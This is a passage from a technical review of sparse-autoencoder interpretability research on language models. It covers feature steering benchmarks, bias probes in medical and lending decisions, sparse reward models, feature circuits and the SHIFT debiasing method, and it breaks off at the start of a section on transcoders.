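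They also used the weights to look for features that influence attention. An attention head lets a token draw information from earlier tokens by comparing a query, which describes what the token is looking for, with a key for each earlier token. Liu and Deng simulated how strongly every feature, acting as a query, would attend to every other feature, acting as a key. They picked out two groups:

- **Query specialists** would give more than 95% of their attention to ten features in at least one head.
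- **Key hubs** would receive, on average, more than 25% of the attention of the ten features that attend to them most.

Removing a query specialist changed the relevant head's attention pattern more than removing a matched feature in 93% to 100% of pairs. The median ratio of the two effects ranged from 43 to 2,161 across tests. Removing a key hub also had the larger effect in 88% to 98% of pairs, with median ratios of 9 to 37.

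These features change what information the model takes from other tokens, so their effect on the answer depends on what those tokens contain. This is one way a feature with a fixed direction could produce very different changes in the output, as in the copying tasks.

### The dispute over steering

Researchers disagree most about whether amplifying an SAE feature is a good way to control a model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. The concepts came from automatic labels of Gemma Scope features.

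Each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read as fluent text (F). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so mentioning the concept is not enough. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half. They also tested how well each method detected the concept in a text:

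| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means takes the average activation vector of texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it. Unlike SAE training, it needs labelled examples, but it is very simple and steered better than the SAE features.

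The table is further evidence that detecting a concept is different from controlling it. Using labelled examples to choose a better SAE feature raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The linear probe detected concepts about as well as difference in means but steered less than half as well. This fits the distinction between filters and patterns, since a probe's weights are a filter and the difference in means is proportional to the pattern.

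SAEs may have scored low because their features have little effect on the output, or because the features have a clear effect that their labels don't describe. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor automatic labels account for at least part of the result.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that researchers had been steering with the wrong features. An input feature responds to a recognisable pattern in the text, while an output feature makes the model produce recognisable words. Labels usually come from the texts that activate a feature, so they describe what the feature responds to and may not describe its effect on the output.

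One feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary". When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly after "She saw a", the model repeated the word "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A feature in layer 22 makes the model more likely to produce the word "hair". Amplifying it by a suitable amount led the model to write about a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess.

To find output features, they list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most directly favours. They then amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and calculate

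P = (1 − r/V) p

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, r is its rank, and V is the vocabulary size. The output score is how much the amplification increases P. An input score measures how many of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature are in the same list of 20.

Of 6,800 randomly chosen features from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, and output scores were high in the last third. Both were usually low in the layers between.

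Keeping only features with a high output score improved steering, but by less than the headline figure of two to three times suggests. These are the scores on AxBench for Gemma-2-9B:

| Features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE score reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All features, tested by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

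Much of the gain, especially in layer 31, preceded any filtering, so it must come from other differences between the experiments. Filtering raised the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. It also removed the concepts whose features had low output scores, while the other methods' scores covered all 500 concepts. Even so, the results show that some SAE features can steer well and that an intervention that takes little compute helps to find them.

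### Better labels and better selection

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed the labels instead. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they checked how well the share of tokens that activated the feature predicted the tag. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, required a minimum output score and kept the 50 best matches.

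With these labels, steering on several forums was about as good as the LoRA result from AxBench and well above difference in means, but still worse than prompting. One successful answer gave the correct French for "good evening" and then, because of an "alcohol" feature, advised the user to drink responsibly. With a "China" feature, the model described Beijing when asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. That answer scored 2 for the concept but 0 overall because it ignored the instruction.

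The comparison favours the new method in some ways, since the 50 best matches for each forum are probably easier than a random sample of automatic labels. Prompting also scored higher on them. But easier labels don't seem to be the whole explanation. On the rating for including the concept, prompting was far ahead of SAE steering with automatic labels, and most of that gap disappeared with the new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with Llama Scope SAEs, so the improvement may not carry over to other models.

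They were surprised that the new labels worked almost as well without the output score, since their method then relied only on association. By contrast, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several steering methods and tasks, that taking the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best choice. Association can evidently produce good candidates, but ranking them by association may not put the most effective ones first.

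A feature that is easy to describe isn't necessarily good for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored each for interpretability and for steering. In a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one is also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering by about 53% over selection by output score, and the relationship between interpretability and steering disappeared.

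Both sides of the dispute agree that prompting works better than SAE steering in all these comparisons on AxBench, and that the choice of feature makes a large difference. As evidence for an explanation, a good steering score shows that a feature can bring a concept into the output at some well-chosen strength, but not how much the feature contributed to an answer at its ordinary strength. A feature with a poor score may still be relevant, because an input feature such as "primary" may help the model interpret the prompt without bringing the concept into the output.

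### Decisions about patients, applicants and borrowers

A few researchers have changed features behind decisions about people, including in medical coding, where standard diagnosis and procedure codes are assigned to patients' records. *Beyond Label Attention* (2024) reports that removing dictionary features strongly affected a model's predictions of these codes, and that about 500 features accounted for many of the effects.

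In the most detailed example, *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) trained a probe on SAE features from two Gemma 2 models to predict from hospital discharge notes whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In both models, the most predictive feature responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

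Ahsan and Wallace then amplified this feature while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Amplifying a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 point in the smaller model and +9 in the larger one. In their written reasoning, the models never used race-related words to explain their answers.

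The size of the increase doesn't measure the feature's ordinary influence, because Ahsan and Wallace used 100 other summaries to choose a steering strength that produced a high share of "yes" answers without making the text too unnatural. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and incarceration, so it may represent more than race, and amplifying it could suggest violence directly. Amplifying the feature for white patients would not reveal this. The experiment shows that the feature can change the judgement, but it can't separate the effect of race from the effect of anything else the feature represents.

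Removing the feature had a more modest effect. Ahsan and Wallace asked the models to invent patients with particular conditions and counted how many were Black:

| Condition | Original model | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes | With the feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

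Removing the feature worked better than the instruction for all three conditions. Part of the change could come from reconstruction error, because the procedure replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction. Removing race-related features did not reliably reduce bias on more realistic tasks, such as judging from a patient's notes whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions.

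The evidence on hiring comes from steering models along a direction for expertise rather than a dictionary feature. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), models assessed 111 résumés for an IT job. Steering changed how many candidates they hired, but hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups. The paper suggests that such outcomes can understate the distinctions a model makes internally, but a model can also encode a distinction without using it in the decision.

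A list of SAE features can also have the opposite problem and miss something that affects the output. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found through steering that information about race could change a model's mortgage decisions. The researchers then looked for the responsible SAE features in four layers. They regressed each feature's activation on the applicant's race, controlling for credit score, income, loan size and other relevant facts, and ranked the features by the weight on race. None of the top features was recognisably about race.

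The model may spread information about race over many features, or the SAEs may have failed to capture it, leaving it in the reconstruction error. In either case, someone checking the model for discrimination could not conclude that it ignored race just because no feature for race appeared in the list.

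## Classifiers and reward models that decide from sparse features

When a language model computes its answer without the SAE, a list of SAE features can miss something that affects the output. A few researchers have prevented this by building the SAE into the model, so that a sparse linear formula computes the decision score from the listed features alone.

Most of this work concerns reward models, which score responses to prompts. Developers use these scores to train chatbots on human preferences, so a flaw in the reward model can end up in the chatbot.

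### A reward model whose last step is a sparse sum

An ordinary reward model is a language model whose final step computes one score instead of a logit for every token. That step is linear, and Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, writes it as r = w · h + b, where h is the final activation vector. Each entry of h therefore contributes an exact amount to the score, but a reader can't interpret the entries.

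Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put SAE features in place of h. They build their model, SARM, in two stages:

1. Train an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each sentence in about a billion tokens of web text. The aim is to get features for the meaning of a whole sentence.
2. Discard the later layers and the SAE's decoder, attach a linear scoring layer to the encoder, and train on pairs of responses that people have compared. The encoder stays fixed, but the scoring layer and the language model's remaining layers change.

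The score of a response is

r = Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i at the response's last token. The largest version has 65,536 features, of which 192 are active at a time. No later layers follow, so a feature's direct contribution, gradient attribution and ablation effect all equal wᵢzᵢ. There is no reconstruction error to account for either, because the model never rebuilds h.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o label the features from texts that activate them. These are four of the labels:

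| Label | Weight |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 |

The signs are what one would hope for. But reward models exist to compare responses, and a preference for response A over response B depends on the difference between their shares:

r_A − r_B = Σᵢ wᵢ(zᵢᴬ − zᵢᴮ)

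Training turns this difference into a probability that people prefer A, 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Suppose "ethical considerations" adds 0.9 to both responses, and "harmful actions and advice" takes 0.4 from B. The 0.9 is the largest contribution to both scores, but it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The preference depends only on the 0.4, which gives A a probability of about 60%. Training compares only responses to the same prompt, so the zero point of the score is arbitrary, and a negative total doesn't mean a response is bad.

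### What the accuracy depends on

Zhang and colleagues tested SARM on RewardBench 2, a set of prompts with better and worse responses:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| SARM-4B | 4.3 | 73.6 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 27 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | not public | 72.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.5 | 71.8 |
| SARM-3B | 2.7 | 64.2 |
| SARM-2B | 2.0 | 62.5 |

SARM-4B had the highest score in the comparison, so a reward model with a sparse last step can be competitive. But its lead was small and uneven. About two thirds of its advantage over Skywork-Llama-8B came from one of the six categories, which covers questions with several acceptable answers. On safety, SARM-4B scored lower than Skywork-Llama-8B (91.3 versus 94.2). The two smaller versions, built from a 3-billion-parameter model, scored below all the ordinary reward models listed, but those models were also larger.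 The fairest comparison would be an ordinary reward model cut off at the same layer, which Zhang and colleagues didn't include.

They replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size. The score fell from 73.6 to 68.4, so the SAE's training helped, but the random version still scored higher than two ordinary 7.5-billion-parameter reward models in the comparison. As with the partly random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues, a good score is weak evidence that the features are the right ones. Here the layers below the encoder can adapt to whatever features they are given.

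Accuracy doesn't help much in choosing the sparsity either. In the 2-billion-parameter version, scores stayed between 62.0 and 62.9 as the number of active features rose from 48 to 240. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that sparsity can determine whether a feature represents one concept or a mixture. Someone who wants shorter explanations could apparently use 48 terms instead of 144 and lose about half a point, but would have to check separately what the features represent.

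### Changing a feature's weight

Multiplying a weight wᵢ by a constant c changes a response's score by exactly (c − 1)wᵢzᵢ. Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of the feature most strongly associated with safe responses in a separate dataset. On RewardBench 2, the scores of the preferred responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while those of all the other responses hardly changed.

Arithmetic guarantees that the weight has the calculated effect, so this experiment tests where the feature is active. The result suggests the feature is fairly specific to good answers about safety. However, the second group combines the rejected responses to safety prompts with responses from every other category. If the change also raised the scores of some unsafe responses, the effect could be hard to see in such a large group. Counting how often the altered model preferred the safe response would settle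 this.

### A cheaper design without exact shares

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and uses a public SAE. It selects the 128 features that are active more often on preferred responses than on rejected ones, and the 128 that are active more often on rejected responses. For each feature, it takes the dot product of the activation vector and the feature's direction, h · dⱼ. A small neural network with 512 hidden units turns the resulting 256 numbers into a score.

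With Gemma-2-9B, SparseRM was more accurate on truthfulness than all the other reward models in the comparison and beat most of them on two safety datasets, while training less than 1% as many parameters. This shows that the selected directions carry a lot of information about preferences. However, SparseRM's small network is nonlinear, so its score can't be split into exact contributions as SARM's can.

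The 256 inputs also differ from the SAE's feature activations. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.3, and only the second feature is active, with an activation of 5, then the first input, h · d₁, is 1.5 even though the first feature is inactive (ignoring the constant vector and the reconstruction error). A label based on the texts that activate the first feature would therefore not describe what the network receives.

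*SteerRM* (2026) points out that SARM and SparseRM both build new reward models and don't correct existing ones. For the same reason, SARM's shares don't explain why another reward model gave a response a low score. *IR³* (2026) comes closer to an after-the-fact explanation. It reconstructs a reward function, trains an SAE on its activations, and lists each feature's share of the score. The SAE is trained with an extra penalty on errors that affect the score, which should make the list more accurate. Some reconstruction error remains, however, so the shares are no longer exact.

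### Imitating a classifier's labels

Le Bail and colleagues use a sparse classifier to explain an existing language model. Their method, ClassifSAE, starts with a model that sorts texts into categories and takes a single token's activation vector from near the end of the network. They train an SAE on these vectors together with a linear classifier that uses only a small subset of the features. The classifier learns to reproduce the language model's labels, including its mistakes, which encourages the SAE to put the features that matter for the label into that subset. A penalty also discourages features from being active in more than a tenth of the texts.

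The classifier is only a training aid. To evaluate the features, Le Bail and colleagues rebuild the activation vector from the subset alone, put it back into the language model and run the remaining layers. They use three main measures:

- **Recovery accuracy** is the share of texts whose label stays the same when the rebuilt vector replaces the original one.
- **The label-flip rate** is the share of texts whose label changes when one feature is then set to zero.
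- **Total variation distance** is half the sum of the absolute changes in the label probabilities when that feature is set to zero.

Flips and distances can give different results for a single text. If removing a feature changes the probabilities of two labels from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.60 and 0.40, the distance is 0.30 but the label stays the same. A change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51 flips the label, but the distance is only 0.02. Across models and datasets, though, the measures were highly correlated and gave the same ranking of methods.

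Both effects can be averaged over all texts or only over those where the feature is active. Setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing, so for label flips

rate over all texts = share of texts where the feature is active × rate in those texts

A feature that is active in 2% of texts and flips the label in half of them has a flip rate of 1% over all texts, the same as a feature that is active in every text and flips 1% of the labels. The average over all texts is useful for judging how much a feature matters to the classifier as a whole. The average over only the texts where the feature is active is more relevant to explaining a single decision, and Le Bail and colleagues use it to compare methods.

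### Influential features and coherent features

Le Bail and colleagues compared ClassifSAE with four other ways of finding 20 features. Independent component analysis (ICA) splits the activations into statistically independent parts. ConceptSHAP looks for directions that preserve the model's predictions. HI-Concept extends ConceptSHAP by also training the features to have large effects when removed. The fourth method trains an ordinary TopK SAE, then selects features with a logistic regression.

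They used seven language models and four tasks, which covered news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and the sentiment of tweets. They measured coherence by how similar the texts that activate the same feature are, according to a separate model that compares sentences. A coherence of 0.47 means that such texts are 0.47 standard deviations more alike than the average pair in the dataset. These are the averages for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters:

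| Method | Recovery accuracy | Labels flipped where active | Coherence | Texts where a feature is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 99.5% | 3.1% | 0.01 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 96.1% | 2.9% | 0.26 | 32% |
| HI-Concept | 99.4% | 26.2% | 0.06 | 59% |
| TopK SAE | 94.5% | 9.0% | 0.15 | 35% |
| ClassifSAE | 97.1% | 12.0% | 0.47 | 10% |

HI-Concept's features had much larger effects than ClassifSAE's, but the texts that activated them had little in common. HI-Concept had the higher flip rate in six of the seven models, while ClassifSAE's features were more coherent in all seven. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where ClassifSAE also flipped more labels (17.6% against 7.3%), so the trade-off between influence and coherence isn't inevitable.

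Le Bail and colleagues write that ClassifSAE was more coherent than every other method for every model and task, but their detailed results contain exceptions. On film reviews, for example, the ordinary SAE was slightly more coherent for three of the models.

The trade-off may arise because broad features are harder to replace. Removing a direction for "sport" could easily change a label, but the texts that activate it would range from boxing to basketball. A "basketball" feature would activate on texts that are more alike, but other sports features could make up for its removal. The coherence measure also favours features about subject matter. A feature for negation could be clear and still get a low score, because negation occurs in texts on all kinds of subjects.

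In the film-review classifier based on Pythia-410M, the effect of removing a single feature depended heavily on the method that produced it. Removing the ordinary SAE's features one at a time almost never flipped a label, but removing ClassifSAE's flipped 16.5% of labels where they were active, and removing HI-Concept's flipped 39.1%. The layer therefore contains directions that strongly affect the label. In a test on news topics with Pythia-1B, removing some of the features associated with a topic did less damage with the ordinary SAE than with ClassifSAE, but removing all of them did about the same damage with both, which suggests that the ordinary SAE's features were partly redundant.

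Larger effects do not make an explanation more faithful, since an accurate score for a weak feature is better than an exaggerated one. Flips and total variation distance are also unsigned, so they don't show which label a feature supports. Le Bail and colleagues assign each feature to the label for which it is most active on average, but this shows an association rather than a causal effect. A signed score requires checking which label's probability fell when the feature was removed.

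### An early design with discrete codes

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, had already built sparse features into whole language models. They replaced the output of an attention head or MLP layer with the sum of the k vectors most similar to it in a learned codebook. Each vector, or code, is either on or off. They then fine-tuned the network to work with these codes at every layer.

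A graded feature, such as a neuron or SAE feature, may seem easy to interpret at high activations while its low activations carry unrelated information to later layers. A code avoids this problem because it is either on or off, so reading the texts that switch it on covers everything it can do on its own.

Tamkin and colleagues tested this on sequences of numbers from 00 to 99, in which each number has only ten possible successors. The model read the numbers digit by digit. Some codes identified the current number with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. When they replaced a number's codes with another number's, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to the other number's successors.

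The readable codes made the model less accurate. With one code active at a time in each position, it produced a valid successor only 63.65% of the time, compared with 96.77% without codebooks. Using 128 codes at a time raised this to 95.82%, but a sum of 128 codes is much harder to read. In a 410-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia text, codebooks lowered next-token accuracy from 50.52% to 46.68%, about the level of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. The codes could still control the output. Switching on codes for football raised the share of generated texts that mentioned it from 7.5% to as much as 95%.

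Later researchers did not widely adopt this design for language models. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) objects that codebooks change the architecture substantially and slow the model down, and that the evidence for their interpretability is mostly qualitative. In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (2024), Eaton, Balloch and colleagues found that codes in a game-playing system were inconsistent and did little to separate concepts. That system is very different from a language model, but the result shows that discrete codes aren't automatically interpretable.

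Codebooks are still used to find concepts, as in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025). Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* continues the broader effort to build features into a language model. It splits its internal vectors into about 33,000 predefined concepts, about 100,000 that the model learns, and a residual for everything else. All of these feed into the logits through a linear path, so each prediction can be broken down exactly into their contributions. But the residual's contribution has no concept attached to it, so readers need to know how large it is.

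### Whether such a model is faithful by construction

Zhang and colleagues write that any reward from SARM can be attributed to a sparse set of interpretable features. If so, SARM would need no separate test of faithfulness. The claim depends both on the reward being an exact sum over features and on further assumptions about what the features mean and where they come from.

SARM's explanation of its final sum is accurate. An inactive feature has no influence on this step, and setting a feature's weight to zero removes exactly the contribution listed for it. Even a suppressor's weight is accurate, because it belongs to the model being explained. None of this applies to the small classifier in ClassifSAE, which only imitates the language model.

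The labels are much less reliable. A polite closing line inviting the user to ask further questions is among the texts that activate SARM's "ethical considerations" feature. A response could therefore gain reward for politeness, and the list would attribute that reward to ethics. The texts that activate "derogatory and offensive" include a mild joke about people from three countries in a bar. One sentence about reusable code activates both "calculations and programming" and "general advice", so the same quality may earn reward under two labels. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SAE training doesn't guarantee features that match the concepts people want.

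An accurately labelled feature can also respond to things its label doesn't mention. When SARM is trained on human preferences, its encoder is frozen but the layers below it are not. Training can improve the score by changing those layers so that existing features respond to anything that predicts a preference. Suppose people tend to prefer longer answers, and after training the "ethical considerations" feature has an activation of 3 on a short, careful answer and 5 on a longer one that is no more careful. Two fifths of the feature's contribution to the longer answer's score would then be a reward for length. GPT-4o labelled the features after this training, so the labels might have reflected a large change in meaning. But it is hard to tell from a list of texts that activate a feature that its strength depends on length. Lengthening responses without changing their ethical content would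 test this directly.

Discrete codes avoid this problem because they have no strength to vary, but the choice between codes can also carry extra information. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, the word "entertainment" activates one code in a negative film review and a different code in a positive one. Negative reviews supply 91% of the words assigned to the first code, and positive reviews supply 97% of those assigned to the second. An explanation that labeled either code "entertainment" would hide most of what the code indicates about the review's sentiment.

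The most serious objection is that the formula doesn't show how the model computed its features. In the extreme case, a reward model could have a single feature called "good answer", equal to its own score, with a weight of 1. The formula would be exact and as sparse as possible, but it would explain nothing. SARM's features are more specific, but identifying "harmful actions and advice" already involves a judgement. If the model recognised harm more readily in one dialect than in another, the list of features would show only that this feature was active.

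SARM's results suggest that much of the computation that tells good responses from bad ones happens before the formula applies. When Zhang and colleagues attached the SAE to layer 7 of the 3-billion-parameter model, the score was only 36.2, compared with 53.6 at layer 10 and 62.5 at layer 14. A weighted sum of early features is evidently not enough for this task. Moving the SAE to a later layer makes the decision more accurate but leaves more of the computation unexplained.

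An exact sum can't easily be extended back through those layers. Nadaf split the scores of two ordinary reward models exactly among their 64 attention and MLP layers, then patched each layer's output from the rejected response into the preferred one. The average rank correlation between the sizes of the exact shares and the patching effects was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. In one example, the last MLP layer had the largest share but almost no patching effect, while the first had by far the largest effect. This is partly expected because replacing the first layer's output at every token gives the later layers much of the other response. Nadaf used only three pairs of responses per model, but the result fits the earlier evidence that direct contributions poorly predict the effects of changing early parts of a model.

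Le Bail and colleagues traced features back to the text of a news story about Lithuania beating the United States at Olympic basketball, which Pythia-1B had misclassified as world news. Two of the three active features were associated with sport. The third was associated with world news and responded strongly to "(AFP) AFP", the name of a news agency. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that this feature led to the mistake. They found the words with a gradient method that they describe as noisy, so it would be worth deleting the agency's name to see whether the label changes to sport.

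## Replacing parts of a model with sparse features

A sparse description of a layer can help explain a decision only if it keeps the information that the rest of the model uses from that layer. Researchers check this with a substitution test, in which they run the remaining layers on the sparse reconstruction and see how much the output changes. Le Bail and colleagues used this test to measure recovery accuracy.

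Researchers can also replace a layer's computation with a transcoder, a sparse network that predicts the layer's output from its input. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) explains why this is riskier than using an SAE to describe activations. An SAE with clear features and a good reconstruction is a valid description of what the activations contain, but a transcoder can produce the right outputs by a method the layer doesn't use, just as two different sorting algorithms can return the same list.

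### What a bound on the loss can certify

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn the substitution test into a mathematical guarantee. They measure a model's loss in bits, as the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1/8, for example, gives a loss of 3 bits. They first average the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over all tokens so that the loss cannot grow without limit.

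They run the SAE on some calibration text, keep the 64 most active features each time, and collect every feature that appears into a pool. Then, on new text,

loss of the original model ≤ R + ε + Δη

- R is the loss after the SAE's reconstruction, built only from features in the pool, replaces the activations.
- ε is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with an unrestricted reconstruction.
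- η is the share of new texts that need a feature from outside the pool.
- Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B.

The bound holds because inserting the SAE changes the loss by ε on average. Restricting the features then changes the loss only on texts that need a missing feature, and by at most Δ.

At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, R is 6.21 bits, ε is 0.92 and η is 0.0029, which gives a bound of 7.17. Allowing for sampling error with 10,000 test sequences raises the bound to 7.92. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also offer a stricter version with a fourth quantity, the logarithm of the number of possible pools of the same size. This quantity makes the estimate of R valid for all those pools at once and raises the bound to 13.74. This is unnecessary for a pool fixed in advance, so they treat the stricter version as a stress test.

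They count a bound as informative if it is below 16.97 bits, the loss from giving every token the same probability. These are some of their results for Llama-3-8B:

| Layer | Same most likely token after the swap | R + ε + Δη (bits) | Test sequences needed to pass the strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 26.3 | never passes |
| 16 | 18% | 17.0 | never passes |
| 20 | 36% | 12.5 | 450,000 |
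| 24 | 47% | 10.7 | 150,000 |
| 30 | 67% | 7.2 | 10,000 |

This is a low standard. The SAE at layer 20 passes even though inserting it changes the model's top predicted token almost two thirds of the time. The certificate also doesn't help determine how good the original model is, since measuring the model directly bounds its loss at 5.5 bits.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it. An SAE at layer 4 or 16 loses so much that no amount of test data would produce a certificate. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that errors from early-layer SAEs started larger and grew quickly in the layers that followed, while errors from late-layer SAEs hardly grew. The choice of layer mattered much less in GPT-2 small, so this pattern may not be general. Keeping 64 features regardless of how each SAE was trained may also have made some SAEs look worse than they are.

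A certificate covers average predictions over many texts, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal explicitly exclude from it any claims about what individual features mean or cause. The pool at layer 30 contained 130,700 of the SAE's 131,072 features. A list of ten features for one decision could therefore be badly wrong even though the whole dictionary has been certified.

### Sparse feature circuits

Explaining a decision requires finding the few features that matter. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) look for them across many layers at once, using SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream. Their graph has a node for every feature at every token position and for every reconstruction error. Including the errors makes the graph account for the model's entire activations.

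They score a node by patching it. For example, the model reads "The teacher", and the score m is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The node's indirect effect is

IE = m(with the node's value from "The teachers") − m(original)

A feature that detects plural nouns should have a large positive effect, because patching in its plural value makes "are" more likely.

Running the model separately for every node would take too long, so they estimate the effects from gradients. To reduce the error, they average the gradient at ten points between the two values. In the earlier worked example, where z₁ = 3 and the slope changes from 0.5 to −1.5 at z₁ = 2, removing feature 1 raises the score by 0.5. Using only the gradient at z₁ = 3 gives an estimated rise of 4.5. Averaging the gradient over z₁ = 0, 0.3, 0.6, …, 2.7 gives a slope of −0.1 and an estimated rise of 0.3.

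The nodes with the largest effects, and the strongest connections between them, form the circuit. To test it, Marks and colleagues set every node outside the circuit to its average value and calculate

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every node is at its average. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone produces the model's full preference for the right verb.

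Sparse feature circuits with about 100 nodes recovered more than half of Pythia-70M's performance on four kinds of subject–verb agreement, and circuits with about 500 nodes did the same for Gemma-2-2B. Circuits made of neurons needed around 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively, to reach half. Marks and colleagues point out that the comparison is not quite fair, because a single error node can contain a whole vector of unexplained information. When they removed the error nodes from the residual stream, the feature circuits' performance dropped sharply.

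The reverse test is more favourable to the features. Ablating only a few of the circuit's features removed the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with every error node left in place. The error nodes are evidently necessary for the model to work normally, but they aren't enough for this task without the features.

Circuits small enough for people to read recover much less of a model's performance. For sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees", Marks and colleagues chose smaller circuits, with 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, so that they could label the nodes by hand. Some features in these circuits detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the end of the clause about the teacher, and others promote "has" or "have". This is a plausible account of how the models do the task, but both circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning that they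 reproduce about a fifth of each model's performance.

### Editing a classifier with SHIFT

Marks and colleagues also used circuits to correct a classifier, with a method they call SHIFT. They trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted the right answer perfectly, so the classifier had no reason to learn the difference between the jobs. SHIFT then works as follows:

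1. Find the circuit of features behind the classifier's correct answers.
2. Have a person read the texts that activate each feature and judge whether the feature is relevant to the job.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the last step of the classifier on the same biased data.

The reviewers judged 55 of the 67 features in Pythia's circuit irrelevant, and 43 of the 46 in Gemma's. The test biographies had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's profession, and how often they matched what one would guess from gender alone:

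| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 87% | 68% | 82% |
| Random features removed | 62% | 88% | 67% | 82% |
| SHIFT without retraining | 89% | 54% | 76% | 52% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93% | 52% | 95% | 52% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93% | 49% | 95% | 51% |

People predicted from the labels that removing certain features would stop the classifier from using gender, and they were right. Removing the same number of random features had no effect. These results are good evidence that the feature lists faithfully represented the classifier's main flaw. SHIFT also needed no examples of female professors or male nurses, which most methods for removing such a bias require.

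A method that uses predefined concepts instead of SAE features reached 90% accuracy in predicting profession for Gemma, better than SHIFT without retraining but worse than SHIFT with it. The bias was also unusually easy to spot, because nearly every feature in the circuits concerned gender. But on realistic medical tasks, Ahsan and Wallace could not reliably reduce bias by removing features related to race. SHIFT can only remove what a reviewer recognises, so it cannot remove bias carried by error nodes, which reviewers cannot interpret.

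### Transcoders and attribution graphs

SAE circuits still leave the MLP layers unexplained, because each layer sits between two sets of features and combines them nonlinearly. A transcoder replaces the whole MLP layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

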